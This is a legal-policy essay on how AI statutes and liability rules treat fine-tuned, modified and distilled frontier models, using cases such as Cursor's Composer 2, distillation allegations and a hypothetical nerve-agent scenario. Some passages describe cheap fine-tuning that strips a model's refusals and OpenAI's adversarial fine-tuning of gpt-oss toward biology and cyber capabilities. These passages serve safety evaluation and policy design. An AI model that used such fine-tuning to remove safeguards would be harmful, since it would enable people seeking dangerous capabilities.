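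The July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act makes the counting clause harder to apply because it uses "other substantial modification" where SB 53 has "other material modifications". The bill elsewhere defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing the weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

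That is a sensible test for when a developer should publish a new disclosure, which is the term's other use in the bill. Publishing a model's weights can make it much more dangerous without changing it, but takes no training compute and so adds nothing to the total.

The definition could also leave out training that ought to count. Some companies continue pretraining an existing model on trillions of new tokens. If a court decided that this was too extensive to be "fine-tuning", it would count only if it were a "substantial modification", and it isn't a change in deployment. The definition is also circular, because it covers only changes to a frontier model, while the counting clause is supposed to determine whether a model is a frontier model. Under a literal reading, no change to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be a substantial modification.

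The problem probably arose because the bill uses "material modification" for changes to a developer's safety framework, so the drafters needed another term for changes to models. They then used that term for both deployment and compute. The Under Secretary must issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, but they would have to stay within the statutory definition. Replacing the phrase in the counting clause with "other further training" would solve the problem.

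### Cursor's Composer 2

Until recently, a modifier who used more compute than the original developer was mostly hypothetical. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued its pretraining on data that emphasised code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning.

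Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base. No independent source appears to have confirmed the proportion. If it is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base.

Cursor is well over the EU threshold, since 3B is nine times a third of B. This result doesn't depend much on the accuracy of Robinson's estimate, because a modifier crosses the threshold once it has done more than a quarter of the total training, and he put Cursor's share at about three-quarters. The EU rule can therefore be applied here without anyone disclosing the actual number of operations.

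For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and how much of reinforcement learning that includes is debatable. Cursor would fall below the line only if this narrower count excluded about eight-ninths of its compute. The Commission also considers who controls the weights when deciding who made a modification. Cursor worked through a platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI, under what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor still looks like the modifier, since it designed the training and sells the result under its own name.

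The extent of Cursor's EU duties depends on B. If B is above 10^25, the EU presumes that Kimi K2.5 has systemic risk, and therefore presumes the same of Composer 2. If B is between 2.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, only Composer 2 passes the 10^25 threshold, because its total includes the compute used to train Kimi. If B is below 2.5 × 10^24, Cursor has only the documentation and copyright duties, and only for what it added.

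Applying the American laws requires a compute figure, and neither company seems to have published one. If Cursor inherits Moonshot's compute, it is a frontier developer when 4B exceeds 10^26, so B must be more than 2.5 × 10^25. If only Cursor's own compute counts, 3B must exceed 10^26, so B must be more than about 3.3 × 10^25. The two readings give different results only when B falls in the fairly narrow range between those figures.

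The two cut-offs for B are even closer when the modifier contributes a larger share of the compute. Composer 2.5, released later in 2026, started from the same base. Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate that Cursor's training made up about 85% of its compute, though Cursor has not confirmed this. On that estimate, the cut-offs are about 1.5 and 1.8 × 10^25. The ambiguity in the American clause therefore matters most for small modifiers like Birch, which are least able to pay a lawyer to resolve it.

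Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 is not a foundation model because it is built for one kind of work. Under SB 53, the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act, a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", and the EU excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. The argument is fairly weak for a coding model that can also answer questions and write plans. It would be stronger for a company that retrained a general model on viral genomes until it could do little else, and that model might be far more dangerous. A duty of care should therefore still cover a model derived from a covered one, even if the modifier has made it less general.

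A regulator also has to know that a model is a modification. Cursor's launch post did not name Kimi as the starting point, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a developer found the connection by noticing the identifier "kimi_k2_p5_rl" while inspecting Cursor's configuration. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about the origins of future models. A statute that uses a relative or cumulative test should require modifiers to name the base model and report how much compute they added.

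## Distilled models

Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5's weights, so a regulator can treat it as a modified copy. A distilled model, called the student, learns to imitate the answers of another model, called the teacher, and doesn't need to contain any of the teacher's weights.

A student model is trained on another model's outputs rather than copied from it, so rules about copies miss it. All four kinds of derivative in SB 1047 were copies of a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that the bill's wording on modifications and added software could have included distillation, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the word "copy". The student can also stay below a compute threshold, because a model usually learns more per token from good answers than from ordinary text.

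### What passes from teacher to student

A developer who can only send prompts to the teacher model trains the student model on the replies. A developer who can run the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the selected token alone. The teacher can also score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

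DeepSeek published unusually clear results on distillation in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them. The table gives scores on a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
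| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| 32-billion model given reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The most useful comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter student and the model in the last row. DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, but the model in the last row received a large amount of reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples and did much worse.

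Far fewer examples can also have a large effect. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter model, s1, on 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model. Its score on the same competition rose from about 27% to 50% after 26 minutes of training on 16 H100 chips. That much computing would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. A thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. The examples taught it to reason at length.

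Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation saves up to about tenfold in training compute. Their evidence predates 2025 and varies widely. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while another model used a fiftieth of the compute. They convert model size to compute by assuming that a student a tenth the size of its teacher needs about a tenth of the compute, but a student that small is often weaker than its teacher.

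None of these tests measures danger. A teacher model that refuses questions about pathogens gives the student no answers to copy on that subject, but the student may still learn to plan experiments or write code without learning to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but the warning is plausible because a developer collecting coding answers has no reason to collect refusals.

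### New York's distillation clause

The State Senate's 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act originally counted a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" as a frontier model itself if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The model it was distilled from had to have exceeded both of the act's main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. The act defined knowledge distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

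An earlier version of the act had no minimum cost for distilled models. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the act pointed out that, without a minimum, a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models might be covered because an intern had spent a few hundred dollars distilling a large Llama model.

At the prices assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model would probably have fallen below that. If its 800,000 examples averaged 8,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the fine-tuning took about 2.5 × 10^21 operations and cost about $3,400. The act counted only the "final training run", which could mean only the fine-tuning. Including the base model's pretraining would bring the total to about $4.8 million, still slightly under $5 million.

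The developer also had to have spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. A startup with one $6 million distilled model would have had no duties until it had built 17 of them. The clause would therefore mainly have covered smaller models from companies that the act already regulated. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many distilled models met the definition in mid-2025, and its answer was probably none. Its forecast was that about six companies besides the frontier developers would pass the $5 million mark by 2029. These estimates are weak evidence, and some of the six might still have fallen short of $100 million.

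Another gap in the definition is that "supervised learning" covers a student model that imitates the teacher's answers but probably not one that learns by reinforcement from the teacher's scores. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as this kind of teacher, having it grade answers against a rubric.

"Larger" and "smaller" are also unclear. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth of its size by total parameters, but only slightly smaller by parameters used per token. A student as large as its teacher falls outside the definition, however much it learned from the teacher.

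The act uses both "similar" and "equivalent", so "similar" must mean something less, but the act doesn't specify how much less. The 32-billion-parameter student's scores were about 91% of R1's in mathematics and 87% in science, while the smallest student's were 36% and 47%. Lawyers could dispute whether a student anywhere between those two is similar. The choice of tests matters at least as much, because a student can match its teacher at virology but not at poetry. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes a White House memo in which the science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models. A developer could cite that statement as evidence that its student is not similar, even if the student had the one ability the act was meant to control.

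A developer can avoid the clause by distilling a second time. Suppose Birch spends $8 million distilling Alder's frontier model, and Cedar then spends $8 million distilling Birch's. Birch's model counts as a frontier model, but Cedar's does not. The act required the teacher to be a frontier model under the main tests, and Birch's qualifies only because it was distilled from one. Cedar's model might still be nearly as capable as Alder's. Adding "directly or through other models" to the clause would close this gap.

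### Proving where a model came from

A regulator would also have to prove that the student learned from a particular teacher. Several accusations in 2026 show how difficult that is.

| Month | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
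| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks |
| September | Three US agencies | These four, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens |
| September | OpenAI | Moonshot AI | "Wide-scale" |

The Alibaba figure comes from CyberScoop, and Ruberry (2026) reported the last accusation in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek in a February memo to a House committee. DeepSeek had not publicly responded to the memo when Liu (2026) reported on it in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* Alibaba had not responded to the accusation against it when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered it for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. None of the six companies named in the September advisory replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six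 Chinese AI firms*.

The most specific reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, after Kratsios accused the company in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Xian wrote that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained most of K3 on Fable 5's answers, but they don't rule out a short final round of fine-tuning on them or the use of older models. Fine-tuning s1 took its developers less than half an hour. The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models to build K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

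China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the companies' behalf, saying that the July accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September it called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

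Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account metadata and information from industry partners. It matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If this is right, it shows who collected Claude's answers, but not which models the companies trained on them or how much the answers helped. Even the teacher model's developer may need time to judge whether another model was trained on its outputs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI made its accusation about ten weeks later.

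The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what the student model learned. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its own student models, roughly five times the number of exchanges that Anthropic accuses it of having with Claude, while s1's developers needed only 1,000. A statute could avoid some of this investigation by requiring developers to record every model whose outputs they deliberately used in training. If a dishonest developer omitted a teacher model, the regulator could penalise the false record without proving how much the student had gained. This duty would be harder to enforce against developers abroad.

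### The removal of the clause

Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendments, which removed the distillation clause, on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* attributes most of the changes to aligning the act with California's SB 53, which has no such clause, and gives no separate reason for the removal.

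A distilled model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations. Suppose Alder trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use and sells only a student distilled from it with 10^25 operations. Alder is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it owes no transparency report for the model the public uses. Pistillo and Villalobos warned of a similar case, which they called an "incognito" teacher. Under New York's original clause, the student would have needed its own safety protocol and safeguards before release if its capabilities were similar to the teacher's and its training cost over $5 million.

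### Ways to cover distilled models

A drafter could add the compute that the teacher model used to generate the training data to the distilled model's total. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act offers some support for this approach, because it lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count toward a model's total compute. The recital does not specify whether this includes data that another company's model generated. A drafter who wants to borrow the rule can first consult the annex on counting compute in the Commission's guidelines.

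Counting the compute a teacher model uses to generate its outputs would do little about distillation through an interface. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a dense teacher with 500 billion parameters needs about 10^12 operations per token.

| Tokens the teacher writes | Operations to add |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10^22 |
| 1 trillion | 10^24 |
| 10 trillion | 10^25 |
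| 100 trillion | 10^26 |

If each of the 13 million exchanges in the MiniMax allegation produced 2,000 tokens, this teacher would have used about 2.6 × 10^22 operations to generate them, less than a three-thousandth of the American threshold. Adding these operations to the total matters only for a developer whose own model generates a large part of a pretraining dataset. This count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is the source of most of its value.

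Pistillo and Villalobos propose two stronger rules. The first would cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute was used to train the student. Even the team behind a $14 fine-tune would be covered if the teacher was large enough. The second would lower the threshold in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They considered this manageable because fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 by the end of 2024. However, the number of models that large has been growing quickly.

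New York's cost floor protects small teams better than a rule based only on the teacher model. But it leaves out purchased data, because the act counted only the price of compute. The September advisory similarly says that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of distilled data. Including payments for another model's outputs would bring the measured cost closer to what the developer spent, although a developer that obtains outputs through fraudulent accounts may pay very little for them.

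Capability is the most direct test for a duty of care. The law could cover any student that performs nearly as well as its teacher on tests of dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, regardless of its other characteristics. But a model that can help build a weapon is equally dangerous whether or not its developer distilled it, so the law could instead compare the student with a fixed standard, which would remove the need to identify the teacher. Either version would still have the problems of capability tests, and a small team may not be able to run the tests.

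The remaining option is to give the teacher's developer a duty to prevent distillation. Most providers of closed models already prohibit it in their terms of service, but those terms do little to stop someone who uses false names and resold access. A security duty could require reasonable monitoring, identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts. The original RAISE Act took a small step in this direction by requiring a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer would test whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced that protocol with California's framework.

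Monitoring can work, at least for a time. Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign before the student model's release, but that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's launch. The advisory suggests subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly flagged customer would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing, which could be dangerous if the customer were a hospital. A security duty also offers little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then generate outputs privately.

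A definition that avoids the main gaps in New York's might read:

> A model is distilled from a covered model if its developer trained it, directly or through other models, on answers or scores that the developer collected, or had someone else collect, from the covered model for that purpose. It must also perform nearly as well as the covered model on tests for abilities that could materially enable a critical harm.

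A cost floor could determine which developers must run those tests before release. The agency could use its power to designate individual models below the floor.

### Training data written by other models

Developers object that a distillation rule would cover ordinary training. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July defending distillation as an essential technique, and that in August Meta released an open-weight model that it had distilled from other models throughout training. The web also contains a lot of model-written text, so a developer can train on Claude's answers without knowing it.

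This objection is strong against a rule that covers any use of another model's outputs, because nearly every new model would then count as distilled and the tenfold lower threshold would in practice apply to everyone. It is weaker against a definition that requires both deliberate collection and dangerous abilities. A company that distils its own model into a customer service assistant has deliberately collected that model's outputs, but the assistant is unlikely to be nearly as capable as the original at designing a pathogen.

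The definition also shouldn't depend on whether the developer had permission to distil the original model. The 2026 allegations are mostly about theft and broken terms of service, but a student model that Alder distils lawfully from its own model can be as dangerous as one that a competitor distils through false accounts.

A developer that gathers text from the web has not collected Claude's answers for the purpose of distillation, even if some of the pages contain them. The words "or had someone else collect" cover a developer that orders a million Claude answers from a data vendor, even if it never dealt with Anthropic. The case is harder if a stranger has already published those answers as a free dataset, because a court would have to decide whether downloading them counts as collecting them from Claude. The statute could settle this by including any dataset that the developer knows consists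 mainly of a covered model's outputs.

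## Dividing the duty between the original developer and the modifier

A statute can cover Birch's chemistry model and still leave open who has to make it safe. Legislatures can choose among four basic rules.

| Rule | Who owes care over the modified model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer keeps the duty | Whoever trained the first version | It may never learn that the modified model exists |
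| The duty passes to the modifier | Whoever made the change | A small modifier may be unable to test the model or pay for the harm |
| Each answers for its own contribution | Both | Courts usually work out the shares only after the harm |
| The duty follows control | Whoever can monitor, change or withdraw the model now | A developer can end its duty by publishing the weights |

### The nerve agent under each rule

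In the nerve-agent story, Alder trained the original model, Birch fine-tuned it, and Cedar sold an assistant built on Birch's version. Suppose Alder never checked whether the model's refusals would survive fine-tuning, although a day's work would have shown that they wouldn't, and that Birch never tested its version.

If the original developer keeps the duty, the case against Alder is strong because Alder skipped a cheap test that would have revealed the problem. After seeing the result, a careful developer would have removed the dangerous knowledge from the model, kept the weights on its own servers, or had a very good reason for publishing them anyway. But Birch and Cedar owe no duty under this rule, so the statute gives them no reason to test Birch's version or notice a Cedar subscriber asking about nerve agents.

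If the duty passes to the modifier, only Birch is responsible. It could have rerun a few safety tests after fine-tuning, but it is a small firm and could never pay the damages from a mass poisoning. Alder also has less reason to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, because its responsibility ends when someone else fine-tunes the model.

If each company answers for its own contribution, a court has to divide the blame. Suppose the damages are $200 million and the court assigns fault like this:

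| Party | Share of fault | Owes | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | 40% | $80 million | Nothing |
| Alder | 30% | $60 million | $60 million or more |
| Birch | 20% | $40 million | $1 million |
| Cedar | 10% | $20 million | $20 million |

If each party pays only its own share, the families receive $81 million. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full $200 million from Alder if it had the money, and Alder could then try to recover some of it from the others. American states differ on which approach applies, so a statute that divides the duty by contribution should specify one.

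If the duty follows control, only Cedar owed care at the time of the crime, because neither Alder nor Birch could withdraw the copy Cedar was running. If Alder had kept the weights and offered the model through an interface, it would have owed care too, so this rule rewards a developer for choosing the one kind of release it can't reverse. A drafter can avoid this by requiring care in the decision to publish, which the developer makes while it still has control.

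None of the rules alone gives all three companies a reason to take the precautions available to them. A statute could require Alder to take care over foreseeable modifications before release, Birch to take care over the changes it makes, and Cedar to monitor the service it runs.

### How SB 1047 combined the rules

SB 1047 drew on all four rules but gave most of the duties to the original developer. The table applies the bill's text, as archived by AGORA, to Alder and Birch. It assumes that Birch's version counts as a derivative, though the drafting gap for cheap fine-tunes makes this uncertain.

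| Provision | Effect in the story | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to stop derivatives causing critical harm | Alder owes care over Birch's version | Original developer keeps the duty |
| Full shutdown | Alder needn't be able to shut down Birch's copy | Duty follows control |
| Very large fine-tunes | A modifier that passed the fine-tuning thresholds would take on a developer's duties | Duty passes to the modifier |
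| Exclusions from "critical harm" | Alder isn't responsible if its model made no material difference | Each answers for its contribution |

The duty over derivatives applied mainly before release, through the safety protocol and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, both of which covered risks from derivatives as well as from the model itself. An earlier draft was more specific about how to look for such risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that draft counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The committee removed this language when it rewrote the definition.

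The June text required "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model or derivative. Critics could read this as the kind of guarantee the committee doubted was possible. The final text required reasonable care, so Alder could comply and still be wrong about what a modifier would do.

The shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the developer does not control copies of published weights on other people's computers. If Birch had fine-tuned the model through Alder's interface, with the weights still on Alder's servers, Alder would have needed the ability to shut down Birch's version. The bill similarly required incident reports only for the covered model and the derivatives that the developer controlled.

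Two of the exclusions limited Alder's responsibility for what others built. The first applied when someone had combined Alder's model with other software and the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm. Alder could have relied on this exclusion if Cedar's search tool had found complete instructions and Alder's model had only corrected the spelling. The second excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable.

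According to the summary, judges would apply the second exclusion by asking whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway. That test works badly when several developers have published equally dangerous models. Alder could argue that the subscriber would have used a rival's model, and the rival could say the same about Alder's. SB 1047 avoided this problem in its separate exclusion for publicly accessible information, which did not count information available only from other covered models. A drafter should apply the same limit to every exclusion that depends on what the criminal could have done otherwise.

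Birch had no duties under the bill because its fine-tuning cost too little. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group quoted in the committee's analysis, complained that exempting models built on a large company's model would entrench that company. The complaint has some force for a firm choosing between fine-tuning an existing model and training a covered model of its own, but less for an ordinary startup, which would also have had no duties if it trained a new model below the threshold.

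The bill voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products, so Alder couldn't use its licence to move its responsibility to Birch. Without that provision, a large developer could have largely avoided the legislature's rule by requiring everyone who downloaded its model to pay its penalties.

Only the attorney general could have sued Alder for breaching the duty. The civil penalty for a first violation was at most 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute, or $14 million for a model whose compute cost $140 million. A court could also award damages. The families could still have brought ordinary negligence claims, including against Birch and Cedar.

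### What product liability adds

American courts have long dealt with machines that someone changed after the sale. Under product liability law, a manufacturer that took care can still be liable for a defective product. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, states the traditional rule, which applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change.

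The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory bought a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moulds. It cut a hole in the gate to suit its way of making beads, and the machine crushed a worker's hand when he reached through. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable.

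On that reasoning, Alder would have a good defence to a design claim over its model, since Birch removed the refusals. But New York courts later made an exception for products that the manufacturer deliberately designed to work without the safety feature. A model published for others to modify may fit that exception. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court added that a manufacturer may have to warn users about foreseeable modifications even when it has a defence to a design claim.

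California gives more weight to foreseeability. There, a modification generally relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Birch's fine-tuning was quite ordinary, so Alder would find this defence harder to use in California.

A separate doctrine protects companies that make parts. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the finished product's design and that integration made the product defective. A steel company therefore doesn't have to check the design of every ladder made from its steel.

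Alder could argue that its model is like the steel and Cedar's assistant is like the ladder. The comparison works for faults that Cedar introduced, such as a search tool that ignores warnings, but less well for the knowledge of nerve agents, which was already in the weights when Alder published them. A court might decide that a model whose refusals disappear after a cheap fine-tune was defective from the start. American courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product, so a statute should state its rule on modifications directly instead of relying on these doctrines.

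The EU has settled that question by including software in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available counts as a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect concerns a part the modification didn't affect. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects that were already there.

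Where safety law sets no other test, the directive treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test has no compute threshold, so Birch's small fine-tune could count as substantial even though it falls far below the one-third threshold in the Commission's AI guidelines. But if Alder's risk assessment had foreseen such a fine-tune, Birch could argue that it was not substantial. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who shared a fine-tune for free.

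### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal product-liability bill for AI in September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act* (2025). The bill (U.S. Senate, *AI LEAD Act*) would make developers liable for carelessness in design or warnings, and strictly liable for products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A "deployer", who uses or operates an AI system, would become liable as a developer by substantially modifying it.

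The original developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the modification, and that exception does not apply to claims of carelessness. In the nerve-agent story, the deaths resulted from both Alder's chemistry knowledge and Birch's fine-tuning, so the families could sue both companies. The bill therefore comes closest to making each company answer for its own contribution.

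However, its definition of substantial modification fits open-weight models poorly. The change must alter the system's purpose, function, design or use, and the developer must have neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Alder published its weights so that people could fine-tune them, and its licence probably allowed this. Birch could therefore argue that its fine-tune was authorised and so was not a substantial modification. A court would have to decide whether permission to fine-tune covers accidentally removing the refusals.

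Birch might still be liable because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "produces" an AI system. A clearer test would be whether the change materially increased the risk of harm, whatever the licence allowed. The bill already partly applies this test, because it excludes modifications that only reduce risk.

The joint-fault clause also needs correcting. It makes the developer and the deployer "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm that each one caused. Joint and several liability normally means that each party can owe the whole amount, so the clause seems to contradict itself. In the $200 million example, Alder could owe up to $140 million more if it is liable for the whole amount rather than only its own portion.

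If the developer is insolvent, the deployer may have to pay everything the developer would have owed, on top of its own share, though it can try to recover the money later. This is hard on the deployer, but it would give companies a reason to check that their suppliers carry insurance.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill from February, would likewise treat a deployer that makes a "material and substantial change" as a developer. Its synopsis does not make this depend on whether the original developer authorised the change.

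Hawley has since proposed a narrower law on hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The resulting bill, introduced with Senator Chris Murphy, would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This division suits a company that sells an agent to a customer, but a firm like Birch, which changes an agent and passes it on without running it, fits neither category well.

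At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness, but Congress would still have to decide whether Alder, Birch or both count as the developer of Birch's version.

### Can a developer answer for unknown modifiers?

Critics of SB 1047 said it was unfair to hold developers responsible for the actions of people they had never met. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers might be liable for uses "over which they have no control", and that this risk would discourage them from publishing their models. It argued that developers could not foresee or block every harmful use, and that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

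The bill's supporters replied that its standard was ordinary. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that negligence law already makes careless people pay for foreseeable harm. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a supporters' page about an earlier draft, said a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities.

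The supporters are right that a developer only needs to predict what kinds of changes people are likely to make to its model, not who will make them. Removing refusals is one of the easiest changes to predict, because people routinely do it to open-weight models and share the results. Very large changes are harder to predict, which is a good reason to shift at least part of the duty to the modifier in those cases.

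The Chamber's point about control still matters, though, because a company can't recall published weights. Nearly all its care has to come before release. If a model could help a novice cause mass casualties and no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, reasonable care probably means keeping the weights private. A duty of care could therefore limit how capable an open-weight model may be, even if the statute never mentions open weights.

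Whether that limit is acceptable depends on what the public would lose. Open weights let researchers study a model and small firms adapt it without asking permission. In Learned Hand's formula, losing these benefits counts toward B, the burden of the precaution. That loss could easily outweigh a small increase in the risk of ordinary fraud, but it is much less likely to outweigh a realistic chance of a pandemic.

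Courts are cautious about holding defendants liable for strangers' crimes. SB 1047 partly addressed this by naming harms that a model "materially enabled" as well as those it caused. A drafter who wants the duty to cover malicious modifiers should state that a later crime or modification does not by itself break the chain of causation.

### Testing for later modifications

OpenAI took this kind of care in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

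*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did this. Its researchers took the role of a hostile modifier and fine-tuned versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, with web browsing for the biology tasks and hacking exercises for cybersecurity. They then compared the fine-tuned versions with other open-weight and closed models.

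The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached that level either. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI did not publish the versions it had fine-tuned for the tests.

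This was a demanding test in one respect, because OpenAI has better training tools than most people who would modify the model. If its own staff could not make the model highly dangerous, a small group of criminals probably couldn't either, at least with the methods of the time. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it tested only two areas, using its own definition of high risk. Methods also improve after release, and someone fine-tuning the same weights today could use training data from much stronger models than existed in August 2025.

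Comparing a model with other open-weight models helps to show what its release adds. But if every developer publishes something slightly more dangerous than the last model, the total increase in danger could be large even though each step looks small. A statute should therefore require developers to assess a model's absolute danger as well as the increase over existing models.

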